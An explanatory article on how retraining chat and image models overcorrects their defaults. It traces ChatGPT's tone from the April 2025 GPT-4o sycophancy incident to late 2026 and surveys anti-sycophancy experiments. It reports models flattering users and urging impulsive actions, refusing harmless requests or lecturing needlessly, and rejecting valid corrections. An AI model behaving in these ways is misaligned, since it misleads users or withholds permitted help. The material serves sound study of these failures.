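# Overcorrection of AI model defaults between versions

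## What a default is and how preference tuning changes it

Overcorrection of model defaults occurs when a developer retrains a chat or image model to remove a habit that users dislike and, as a side effect, the new version shows the opposite habit, a different habit, or less variety than before. Nobody appears to have counted how often this happens.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports a small laboratory example of overcorrection. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open chat model from Meta, to stop abandoning correct answers when a user merely objects. The training reduced the model's sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy), and on one set of fact-checking questions it gave in to objections 32.9 percentage points less often. But the model also became much harder to correct. When its first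 answer was wrong and the researchers gave it a reference note containing the evidence, it switched to the right answer 53.7 points less often than before the training, or 48.9 points less often if the note was presented as the user's own opinion.

A default is what a model does when the prompt leaves a choice open. If someone asks for a poem about the sea without naming a form, the model's choice between rhyme and free verse is a default. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which presents the company's published rules for model behaviour, uses the term similarly, for the assistant's "best guess" when neither the user nor the developer has stated a preference. OpenAI lets context alone change defaults of tone and style, but wants defaults such as truthfulness to change only on explicit instruction. The company intends these defaults, but a model also has defaults that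 nobody intended, and most of the complaints about flattery, overused punctuation or glossy pictures concern those.

Small habits become noticeable at the scale of these products. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with ChatGPT's product lead Adam Fry, gives figures of 1.2 billion weekly users and 1.5 billion generated images a week. A visual quirk in one image out of a hundred would appear in 15 million images a week. People also grow attached to defaults. In *Lecture 13* of his course on model training, the researcher Nathan Lambert recalls that when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within about a day.

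### How developers make a chat model

In pretraining, the first stage, developers train a neural network on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Lambert, in *Lecture 1* of the same course, puts the usual amount at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, selected from ten to twenty times as much raw material. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. In Lambert's example, models were given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. A base version of Llama 3.1 supplied George W. Bush and went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, an open chat model, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. Answering the question and then stopping is a default created by the later stages of training.

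The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts and good answers, written by people or other models, and train the model to reproduce those answers. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 examples for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, and the Tülu 3 recipe used about a million. This teaches the model the question-and-answer format. Lambert adds that the model often learns specific strings of words too, so it can acquire a verbal habit before anyone has compared two of its answers.

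Preference tuning then trains the model on judgements of which of two or more outputs is better. It uses comparisons because most people can tell which of two poems is better, but few can write a great one. Lambert gives an example with two one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue. One is that molecules in the air scatter short wavelengths, and the other is that it's "basically just physics". A judge picks the better output. The judge used to be a person but is now often another AI model.

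Developers have two main ways of using these judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a second model, called a reward model, to stand in for human judgement by scoring outputs. They train it on the collected choices so that it scores preferred answers above rejected ones. Then the chat model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to read those answers, which makes the method cheap enough to run at scale, but the chat model can also learn the reward model's errors. Lambert lists some familiar results. If longer answers score higher, the chat model becomes wordy; if agreement scores higher, it becomes sycophantic; and if caution scores higher, it refuses harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a process on Linux.

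A model trained on the score alone could drift into answers that score well but read badly. To limit this, developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before preference tuning, called the reference model, and subtract points as the new model moves away from it. The deduction is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Its strength is set by a number written β (beta). Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the larger β is, the closer the model stays to its starting point and the less freedom it has to pursue reward.

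The KL penalty only partly guards against overcorrection. It measures how far the model has moved from the reference model, but not how close it is to the amount of flattery, or the number of exclamation marks, the developer wanted. A correction can therefore stop short of the intended level if the penalty is strong, or go past it if the penalty is weak.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chat model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, using the reference model as the baseline, and β again controls how far the model may move. DPO is simpler than RLHF and needs less computation. Ma and colleagues used it for the experiment with Llama, and their choice of data helps explain the outcome. The pairs taught the model to keep a correct answer under pressure,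 but included no cases in which it should have changed its answer. The researchers had a separate set of pairs for those cases and left it out of this run.

Developers now also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and leading models go through many rounds of training. Some laboratories train several specialist models and merge their skills into one model at the end. Lambert reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 used nine specialists. With so many steps, outsiders can seldom tell which one changed a chat model's tone between versions.

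### Image models

Image models go through the same stages. Alibaba's Ovis Team describes one complete pipeline in *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025). During pretraining, the model learned to turn visual noise into pictures that fit their captions. The team then fine-tuned it on a smaller collection of cleaner, sharper images.

For the DPO stage, the team made pairs by taking one picture from a pool of attractive images and having the model generate another for the same prompt. Scores from several automatic programs determined which image in each pair was preferred. The same kind of program had already filtered about 90% of the pool for visual appeal, so automatic scoring largely determined the preferences that shaped this model's defaults. A final stage of reinforcement learning, about 500 steps long, focused on rendering legible text inside images.

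The Ovis pipeline also shows a limit of the KL penalty. The team used the fine-tuned model as the reference for DPO, then measured the penalty in the reinforcement-learning stage from the model that DPO had produced. Each stage limited movement from its own reference model, but neither limited the total distance from the fine-tuned model, and several modest moves in one direction can add up to a large one. The same could happen across releases if each new version starts from the last.

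Developers deliberately tune image models for looks. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes an RLHF stage meant to close a persistent gap between the model's outputs and human aesthetic expectations. The rewards progress from faithfulness to the prompt, to texture, to portraits.

### Changes that do not come from preference tuning

Two versions of a product can behave differently for reasons unrelated to preference judgements. The quickest thing to change is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's first message. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company edited GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday night, after an update had made the model too flattering. The edit changed the default behaviour of the same trained model and, by OpenAI's account, relieved much of the problem.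 The company then began restoring the earlier model, which took about a day.

Data filters change defaults more slowly. If a developer discards most pictures in a certain style before training, the model will rarely draw in that style, even though no judge voted against the style. The RLHF Book's *Product, UX, and Model Character* chapter describes extensive filtering and synthetic data as ordinary tools for making small changes to a model's personality over time.

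Product settings also affect how a model behaves. OpenAI says its Model Spec covers only the model, while the product also includes custom instructions, memory and monitoring. The company has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

Outsiders usually lack the access needed to separate these causes. The cleanest approach is to run the same prompts, under the same settings, on copies of a model saved before and after each stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, could do this because the makers of Olmo 3, an open family of language models, release such copies. In one branch of the family, they found that most of the loss of variety came at supervised fine-tuning, before preference tuning had begun. With a closed product, outsiders see only the combined effect of the changes. OpenAI,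 for example, made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and each combined many smaller adjustments that the company had tested separately.

### Reversal, substitution and narrowing

An overshoot is a correction that pushes a behaviour past its intended level. A reversal is an overshoot that ends in the opposite fault, as when a model that used to give in to pressure now rejects sound evidence. In substitution, a different habit replaces the suppressed one. For example, a hypothetical developer trains a model not to use exclamation marks, and the next version puts capital letters in the same places. Narrowing is a loss of variety across outputs, whichever style becomes dominant, and is known in the technical literature as mode collapse.

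Karouzos and colleagues measured narrowing by generating 16 outputs for each prompt and calculating how many were effectively different. The score ranges from 1, if all 16 have the same meaning, to 16, if they have nothing in common. It fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished models. Images show a similar pattern. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image generation, links deeper supervised fine-tuning to sharper, more conventional pictures.

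Narrowing reduces the spread of a model's outputs, whereas reversal shifts their centre to the opposite side. People easily mistake narrowing for reversal because both can make a model sound monotonous. For example, a model might give 40 gushing, 40 neutral and 20 curt replies out of a hundred. If its successor gives 100 neutral replies, nearly all the variety is gone, but the model has not swung to the opposite extreme. If the successor instead gives 20 gushing, 40 neutral and 40 curt replies, its outputs are just as varied as before but now lean towards curt rather than gushing.

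Narrowing may also come with an improvement that users want. Karouzos and colleagues found that, on creative-writing prompts, an AI judge preferred the finished Olmo models to the base model in more than 97% of comparisons, even though the finished models produced far fewer kinds of story. This loss of variety is a real drawback, but if it counted as an exaggerated opposite habit, almost every tuned model would be overcorrected.

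### What counts as evidence of overshoot

To show that a correction overshot, we need to know the starting level, the intended level, and that the new level is past the intended one. Without an intended level, nobody could tell a successful correction from an excessive one. For example, suppose a model writes 12 exclamation marks per thousand words and its developer wants 3. The correction overshot if the next version writes 1, but fell short if it writes 5, even if users find the change abrupt.

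The intended level is usually the hardest of these to establish. Developers seldom publish a number for warmth or flattery, and a release note that promises less flattery leaves open how much less is intended. OpenAI's Model Spec is more useful because it describes a public target in words, though the company says its models do not fully meet it, in part because training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec. User complaints are weaker evidence. If people call a new version cold, some of them wanted more warmth, but the version may be exactly as warm as the developer intended.

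Tests must also measure both faults, abandoning correct answers and rejecting valid corrections. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) notes that studies of sycophancy under challenge have mostly counted only abandoned correct answers, and a model that never changes its answer would score perfectly on such a test. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), models fine-tuned on anti-sycophancy examples accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of valid corrections from users. Models trained with the paper's proposed method accepted 64.8% to 79.6%, so a model that resists pressure does not have to reject so many valid corrections.

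The experiment by Ma and colleagues meets the standard, but the opposite fault appeared well before the original one had gone. They compared the model with its earlier self on the same questions, and they stated that they wanted it to yield little to bare pressure and update much more on evidence. Its acceptance of evidence instead fell by 53.7 points. On a separate sample from the same question set, the original model had accepted a neutral reference note about 80% of the time, so a fall of that size removes most of the behaviour. The original model had also caved to pressure 91.2% of the time on that sample, and a reduction of 32.9 points would still leave it caving in more than half of cases. Someone who measured only caving would have concluded that the correction had not gone far enough, and might have trained harder.

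The same method did not always have this effect either. When the researchers trained and tested the same Llama model on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things, caving fell by 41.9 points and acceptance of evidence rose by 9.6 to 11.3 points.

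## ChatGPT's tone from April 2025 to late 2026

In April 2025, users complained that ChatGPT flattered them, and in August that it had become cold. By March 2026, OpenAI was conceding that its most-used chat model could sound "cringe". This sequence looks like oscillation, meaning repeated changes of direction in one behaviour over successive releases, larger than measurement noise. Confirming that depends on whether the complaints concern the same behaviour and on what OpenAI changed each time.

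### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation of what followed, the update was meant to make the default personality feel more intuitive and work better across many tasks. But the updated model praised users and agreed with them far too readily. Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* that by 29 April the company was trying to fix the problem "asap". More seriously, the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, as OpenAI wrote in a longer account on 2 May.

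The update combined several changes, including new ways of using user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

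Changing the weights of two rewards can shift a model from frankness to flattery, even if each reward scores answers exactly as before. Suppose, hypothetically, that the primary reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If the primary reward has 80% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.5 points. At equal weights, it loses by 0.25 points. OpenAI did not give the actual weights, and it called its diagnosis an early assessment.

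OpenAI checked this model in several ways before launching it. Offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good. Safety evaluations focused on harm by malicious users, so a model that was too agreeable to ordinary people could pass them. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and these users seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model. Some reported that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not explicitly told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of the process.

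The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this fault. They tracked thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the new reward had trained the model to earn better thumbs ratings, so it was likely to do well. A few testers were uneasy, but OpenAI went with the good test results, a decision it later called wrong.

On 28 April, after the emergency edit to the system prompt, OpenAI began restoring the previous version. A rollback cannot overcorrect, because it restores the old behaviour unchanged. Any overcorrection would have to come from later training, which OpenAI said would explicitly steer models away from sycophancy and give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good.

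### GPT-5 and the complaint of coldness

GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. OpenAI had worked to reduce sycophancy while developing it. *Egy korszak véget ér*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, reports that sycophantic answers in the company's targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. In the company's early measurements of real use, excessive agreement fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

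Many users disliked GPT-5. The Independent reported that people used to a sociable, positive assistant complained that ChatGPT had become less friendly. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025) also lists complaints about shorter answers, slower responses and tighter prompt limits, and some users suspected that OpenAI was saving money. OpenAI restored GPT-4o and, within days, announced a warmer GPT-5.

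Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* quotes OpenAI's announcement, which said GPT-5 had felt too formal. OpenAI said users would now notice small touches such as "Good question" or "Great start", which it distinguished from flattery. It added, "Internal tests show no rise in sycophancy compared to the previous GPT-5 personality." Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* objected that OpenAI had not explained how praising a user's input differs from sycophancy. On OpenAI's developer forum, *Mob Rule and Sycophancy* complained that "Great question!" now appeared in responses where it had not before.

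The forum complaint and OpenAI's test result can both be right. If a model starts writing "Good question" before giving the same correct answers, its score would not change on a test that counts how often it endorses users' false claims, but it would change on a test that counts unearned praise. OpenAI's post is weak evidence because it gave no figures and did not describe the tests. It does suggest that a developer can make a model somewhat warmer without making it more likely to agree with mistakes.

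GPT-5 is the most likely reversal in this history. OpenAI had a model that flattered people, said it would train against flattery, and then released one that many people found cold. A reviewer at VICE described the change as OpenAI backtracking to a more objective tone, and preferred the new tone. But GPT-5 was also a new system that switched automatically between models and differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides friendliness. The sycophancy figures do not measure warmth, and OpenAI had not said how formal it meant GPT-5 to be. The laboratory experiments in the next section separate the effect of anti-sycophancy training from these other changes.

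### Warmer by default, then more measured

The next few changes all made ChatGPT warmer. In November 2025, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) introduced GPT-5.1 Instant, the version built for quick replies, as "warmer by default and more conversational". The announcement compares the old and new models' answers to a stressed user who wants relaxation tips. GPT-5 went straight to a list, while GPT-5.1 Instant began "I've got you, Ron" and mentioned everything Ron had going on lately. Both gave nearly the same advice, recommending breathing exercises, a walk, some stretching and a warm shower. The name and the reference to Ron's life presumably came from information ChatGPT had about him, so some of the added warmth may have depended on personalisation as well as training.

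OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 for ChatGPT Users a Week After Declaring 'Code Red'* (2025) again reported a warmer, more conversational tone. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* state that on 22 January 2026 the company rewrote GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt to make its default personality even more conversational. Counting the August update, this was the fourth announced change in the same direction.

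OpenAI then changed direction, updating GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February to be "more measured and grounded in tone". The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* quotes the chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it "Not a huge change". Three weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), which announced a replacement model, acknowledged that GPT-5.2 Instant could sound "cringe" and overbearing, and sometimes made unwarranted assumptions about what users intended or felt. It gave "Stop. Take a breath." as an example of the phrasing OpenAI was cutting back.

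Less than four months earlier, OpenAI had used almost the same words to advertise a warmer model. The GPT-5.1 announcement includes a reply to someone who had spilled coffee on themselves before a meeting, which ends "Take a breath. You're good." OpenAI may have changed its view of how much warmth was right, or the model may have used a pleasant phrase so often that it became grating.

OpenAI illustrated GPT-5.3 Instant's tone with a user who asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant's answer opened with "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." OpenAI called this opening unnecessary and unhelpful, and said the new model goes straight to the answer.

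The new answer drops that line but keeps much of the reassurance. It begins with the claim that many smart, attractive people struggle with dating in the city, usually not because something is wrong with them. Later it includes a suggestion that San Francisco is especially hard on "high-quality people", the line "You might not be the problem", and a statement that the situation is not a personal failure. If anything, this is more flattering than before. The format is no lighter either. The old answer had six numbered points and a "Brutally Honest Question", while the new one has nine numbered points and an "Honest answer". The new answer also describes what the user tends to want from relationships and mentions their upcoming move to New York. Both answers end with a request for more information, introduced by "If you want".

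On 16 March, 13 days after releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI updated it to reduce teaser phrases, giving "If you want…" as one example. That phrase already appears in sample answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Instant, so the habit is older than GPT-5.3 Instant and didn't arise to replace the reassurance that OpenAI had just cut.

### Fewer refusals in GPT-5.3 Instant

Users had also told OpenAI that GPT-5.2 Instant was preachy and refused questions it could safely answer. The company's example is a request for help with trajectory calculations for a very long archery shot. GPT-5.2 Instant agreed to help with the physics, then explained at length that it could not help anyone hit a real target before giving the standard formulas. GPT-5.3 Instant used much the same physics but left out the long preamble and was willing to calculate for a real bow. It asked for details such as the arrow's weight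 and worked through an example in which an arrow leaving the bow at about 91 metres per second could travel roughly 845 metres, ignoring air resistance.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, shows whether the model also became more willing to produce content that OpenAI forbids. The scores give the share of answers that stayed within the rules. OpenAI built the tests around conversations that its existing models had handled badly, so the scores do not represent ordinary use. In May, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reported new scores for the older models alongside those for the new one.

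| Category | GPT-5.2 (March) | GPT-5.3 (March) | GPT-5.2 (May) | GPT-5.3 (May) | GPT-5.5 (May) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.926 | 0.866 | 0.940 | 0.857 | 0.806 |
| Self-harm | 0.923 | 0.895 | 0.936 | 0.884 | 0.878 |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.965 | 0.926 | 0.959 | 0.925 | 0.934 |
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 0.832 | 0.921 | 0.947 | 0.927 | 0.957 |
| Graphic violence | 0.852 | 0.781 | 0.766 | 0.867 | 0.703 |

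GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than its predecessor on sexual content and self-harm in both the March and May scores. The share of rule-breaking answers on sexual content rose from 7.4% to 13.4% in the March figures and from 6.0% to 14.3% in the May figures. The score for violent illicit behaviour, probably the closest category to the archery question, also fell both times, though OpenAI said the March decline had low statistical significance.

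The other two rows show why a single comparison is weak evidence. On graphic violence, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 7 points worse than GPT-5.2 Instant in March but 10 points better in May. On non-violent illicit behaviour, it went from 9 points better to 2 points worse. Both comparisons use the same model names, but the May test is not an exact repeat because OpenAI tests the latest version of each older model.

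The release that cut refusals also scored worse in at least two categories of forbidden content, though OpenAI does not say that one caused the other. The score for sexual content fell further, by a statistically significant amount, with GPT-5.5 Instant, so the effort to cut refusals in March may not be the whole explanation. OpenAI also reported that trials with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, and that separate safeguards in ChatGPT catch some of the sexual content. The March model did not drop caution everywhere. On a set of health conversations, it scored 4.0 points higher than GPT-5.2 Instant at hedging where the uncertainty was unavoidable.

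OpenAI said the new model "significantly reduces" unnecessary refusals but gave no figure. Without one, it is impossible to tell how much usefulness the model gained in exchange for the lower safety scores, or whether OpenAI overcorrected by going further than it intended.

### From emoji to interactive answers

After March, OpenAI's announcements dealt more with layout than with warmth. GPT-5.5 Instant followed on 5 May, and Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* reported fewer gratuitous emoji, fewer needless follow-up questions and less cluttered formatting. The GPT-5.3 announcement had showcased a sombre poem about a retiring postman that ended with a mailbox emoji. A further update on 28 May reduced overlong and bullet-heavy answers, and 9to5Mac's *OpenAI just updated how ChatGPT’s most-used model works again, details here* reported another adjustment after that.

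In August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) promised more direct answers and tighter formatting. It also returned to the problem of April 2025, promising that the model would offer a correction when simply agreeing would not be useful. Paying users now got both quick replies and longer reasoning from one model, partly so that the tone would not change when they asked for more thought.

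GPT-6 reached ChatGPT's chat tab on 7 October 2026. That day's entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* covers format and speed. The model can mix text with diagrams, calculators and games, and can start answering while it is still working. Wheatley (2026), in *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive*, described the change as a move away from walls of text. Neither account mentions a change in warmth or flattery. Adding working tools such as a bill splitter does not reverse OpenAI's effort that spring and summer to remove clutter such as decorative emoji.

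Sycophancy was back in the news by November. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) attributes this to a University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M study, which found that persistent pushback could get chatbots to repeat obvious falsehoods. The University of Cincinnati said AI companies had made substantial changes since the study, so the findings may not apply to GPT-6.

### Whether the tone oscillated

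OpenAI described ChatGPT's default as becoming warmer four times between August 2025 and January 2026, then more restrained in February and March 2026. Counting the coldness that users noticed when GPT-5 came out, the tone changed direction twice in about seven months. This looks like an oscillation, but nobody has established its size. The announcements contain no score for warmth, so there is no way to tell whether GPT-5.3 Instant was colder than the original GPT-5, or much warmer and only less gushing than GPT-5.2.

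OpenAI measured a large fall in sycophancy from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and no rise when it then made GPT-5 warmer. These measurements cover at least part of the period and show no swing back and forth. ChatGPT's tone appears to have swung partly because people treat flattery, friendliness, preachiness and heavy formatting as a single quality.

It also comes from users who want different things. In its first statement on the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI noted that one default could not suit 500 million weekly users, and in November 2025 it added that preferences vary even between one person's conversations. If 30% of users want more warmth, 30% want less and the rest are content, a slight move either way will bring complaints from one of the dissatisfied groups, and a slight move back will bring them from the other. Press coverage would then alternate between "too cold" and "too gushing" even if the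 model had barely changed. According to TechRadar's *Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity*, users initially found GPT-5 both robotic and sycophantic, which makes little sense as a single shared judgment but is easy to understand if users disagreed with one another.

OpenAI's response fits the explanation that users' preferences are divided. With GPT-5.1, it expanded its menu of personalities to eight, from Friendly to Cynical, and began testing separate controls for warmth, brevity and emoji. Divided preferences explain the alternating complaints well, but OpenAI did change the default each time.

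Safety work may also explain some of the change in tone. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares versions of GPT-5 from 15 August and 3 October 2025. The share of acceptable answers rose from 0.273 to 0.926 in difficult conversations about mental health, and from 0.507 to 0.976 in conversations where a user might come to rely on ChatGPT emotionally. OpenAI had trained the model, with guidance from mental health experts, to recognise distress and calm things down. Such training could have affected ordinary chats too. A model that tells someone with a dating question that they are "not broken" sounds as if it is responding to a person in crisis. The "cringe" of GPT-5.2 would then be a side effect of safety training rather than an overcorrection for earlier coldness. This link is a guess, because OpenAI has not traced those phrases to a cause. Lawsuits may also have encouraged caution,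 but OpenAI's release announcements do not connect any change of tone with litigation.

Some users were also comparing versions that were not consecutive. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March 2026, it moved existing GPT-5.1 Instant conversations to GPT-5.3 Instant, so people who had stayed with the older model skipped GPT-5.2. During 2025 ChatGPT also sent some sensitive conversations to a different model, so two people could give quite different but accurate descriptions of ChatGPT in the same month.

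Complaints can also persist after the behaviour has changed. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* contrasts users who believe the flattery is as bad as ever with a reviewer whose five informal tests suggested otherwise. Five tests are not many, but they did examine the model's behaviour, whereas a complaint may reflect an old version, a personal setting or a memorable bad answer.

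## Experiments on reducing sycophancy

Experiments, unlike the release of GPT-5, can isolate the effect of training against flattery. Researchers train or instruct a model to resist users' mistaken claims, then compare it with the original on the same questions. They can also measure both how often the model gives in to unsupported pressure and how often it refuses a valid correction.

The experiments mostly test deference on facts rather than tone. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats echoing a user's false claim and praising the user ("You are fantastic") as separate behaviours. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found no consistent evidence that deference on facts shares a mechanism with overly positive feedback. The results below are therefore better evidence about whether a model becomes stubborn than about whether it becomes cold.

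### One question, two tests

Ma and colleagues test each model in two turns. The model answers a question on its own, and the follow-up message depends on whether the answer was right. Suppose the question is who composed the Violin Concerto No. 1 in G minor. If the model correctly answers Max Bruch, the user says they think it was Tchaikovsky and asks whether the model is sure. The user has given no reason to change the answer, so the model should keep it. If the model wrongly answers Tchaikovsky, it receives a reference note about Bruch's concerto and should change its answer.

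The yielding rate is the share of correct answers that the model abandons under pressure. The updating rate is the share of wrong answers that it corrects after seeing the evidence. A model that always gives way scores 100% on both, and a model that never changes its mind scores 0% on both. A good model yields rarely and updates often, so a developer who measured both rates before a release would detect either extreme.

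*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, whose method is called SMART, uses a weaker kind of correction. The researchers took 1,000 cases in which a model had answered wrongly and had the user suggest the right answer while admitting to being unsure. In the concerto example, the user would suggest Bruch without citing anything.

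That message looks just like a mistaken suggestion, so the model can only respond well if it recognises Bruch as the better answer once someone mentions him. Shapira and colleagues argue that a change of answer is warranted if the support available at the time justifies it, whether or not the new answer is correct. By that standard, a model that rejects a hesitant, unsupported suggestion may be behaving reasonably. Rejecting a reference note is much clearer evidence of overcorrection.

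### What training did to both faults

The SMART paper compared several remedies on three open models, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, each with about 7 billion parameters. The remedies included prompting the model to think step by step, fine-tuning it on examples that disagree with users' false claims, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to one prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. The SMART method searches through many lines of reasoning, rewards each step that makes the right answer more certain, and trains the model with those rewards.

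The table gives percentages for Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, in that order. The middle column shows how often each model answered correctly when the user's question contained a false claim.

| Method | Correct despite a false claim | Valid corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 6.8 / 8.1 / 11.5 | not reported |
| Step-by-step prompt | 4.2 / 9.3 / 7.5 | 75.2 / 60.9 / 73.3 |
| Anti-sycophancy fine-tuning | 20.1 / 23.8 / 21.6 | 35.2 / 27.4 / 46.7 |
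| GRPO | 28.0 / 31.4 / 37.0 | 47.8 / 35.9 / 50.2 |
| SMART | 48.4 / 42.6 / 50.3 | 72.1 / 64.8 / 79.6 |

When given no false claim, the three models answered 48.9%, 48.4% and 56.7% of the questions correctly, so SMART recovered most of the lost accuracy. SMART's 48.4% for Llama 2 may be a misprint, because the paper also reports a gain of 31.6 points, which would give 38.4%.

Fine-tuning made the models reject more than half of the valid corrections, yet false claims still misled them most of the time. The step-by-step prompt barely reduced sycophancy, but on Llama 2 it led the model to accept more corrections than any other method did. The corrections in that test were all valid, so a model that agrees with whatever the user suggests would score well on it.

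Without a figure for untreated models, nobody can tell how much fine-tuning reduced the models' acceptance of corrections, or whether they were already reluctant to accept them. The fine-tuning examples also dealt with false claims inside a question, whereas the correction test used a follow-up message.

Ma and colleagues measured four open models on four sets of questions before training them to keep correct answers under pressure. The training reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. In 9 of those 12, the model also became less willing to update on at least one form of evidence. Some of these losses were tiny, including one of 1.2 points, but others were large. On mathematical word problems, Llama 3.1's rate of yielding fell by 25.9 points, but its acceptance of a worked solution also fell by 18.3 points, or by 53.2 points when the user presented the solution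 as their own view.

The four failures all involved Qwen3-8B. Before training, this model abandoned only 17.1% of its correct answers on average, while the other three abandoned between 49.9% and 73.6%. Training it to resist pressure made it give in more often on every set of questions, by 4.5 to 17.4 percentage points.

Training only on accepting evidence could cause the reverse problem. On the same word problems, it made Llama 3.1 accept a reference note 15.0 points more often and yield to bare pressure 11.7 points more often.

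### Telling a model not to be sycophantic

Developers can also try an instruction in the prompt, as OpenAI did in its emergency edit for GPT-4o. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tested how well a simple instruction works. They asked six models contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether video games make children smarter, and added a remark that leaned one way or the other. Their score compares how often a model says yes under the two kinds of remark:

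S = log₁₀ (share of yes answers when the user leans towards yes ÷ share of yes answers when the user leans towards no)

If a model answers yes 60% of the time when the user leans towards yes and 30% when the user leans towards no, S is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3. A score of zero means the user's leaning has no overall effect, and a negative score means the model tends to answer the opposite way.

The researchers then told the models not to be sycophantic and not to let the user's premise influence the answer. This helped some models, but it made Llama 4 Scout agree with users more and pushed Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, further towards disagreeing with them. The instruction helped least when the user sounded certain, which is when sycophancy was strongest.

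A longer prompt worked better. It gave ten worked examples and asked the model to consider what it would say if the user had suggested the opposite. When users said that something was "probably" true, this prompt lowered Llama's average score from about 1 to 0.07. A score of 1 means that the model was ten times as likely to say yes if the user leaned that way, and a score of 0.07 means that it was about 1.2 times as likely.

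Claude Haiku overcorrected. The longer prompt moved its average score for the "probably" remarks from almost exactly zero to −0.24. This made it only about 57% as likely to say yes when the user leaned towards yes as when the user leaned towards no. These questions have no agreed answers, so the model was not necessarily wrong more often, but the user's wording was still affecting its answers, now by pushing them away from the user's view.

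Anti-sycophancy instructions can also make models less definite when they are already right. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) examined cases in which a user stated a false belief. An anti-sycophancy instruction often reduced agreement with that belief, by up to 6.5 percentage points. But it also led DeepSeek and Doubao to change 21.8% and 20.9% of their correct answers, respectively, to expressions of uncertainty when their reasoning modes were off. Qwen did this much less, and all three did it less often with reasoning on.

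### Why yielding and updating move together

Shapira and colleagues propose that models are sycophantic because they give too much weight to claims in the conversation, whoever makes them. This is broader than the common explanation that models seek the user's approval. The researchers told four leading commercial models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief swayed the models by a similar amount in both cases. False claims from apparently credible sources swayed them more than the user's belief did.

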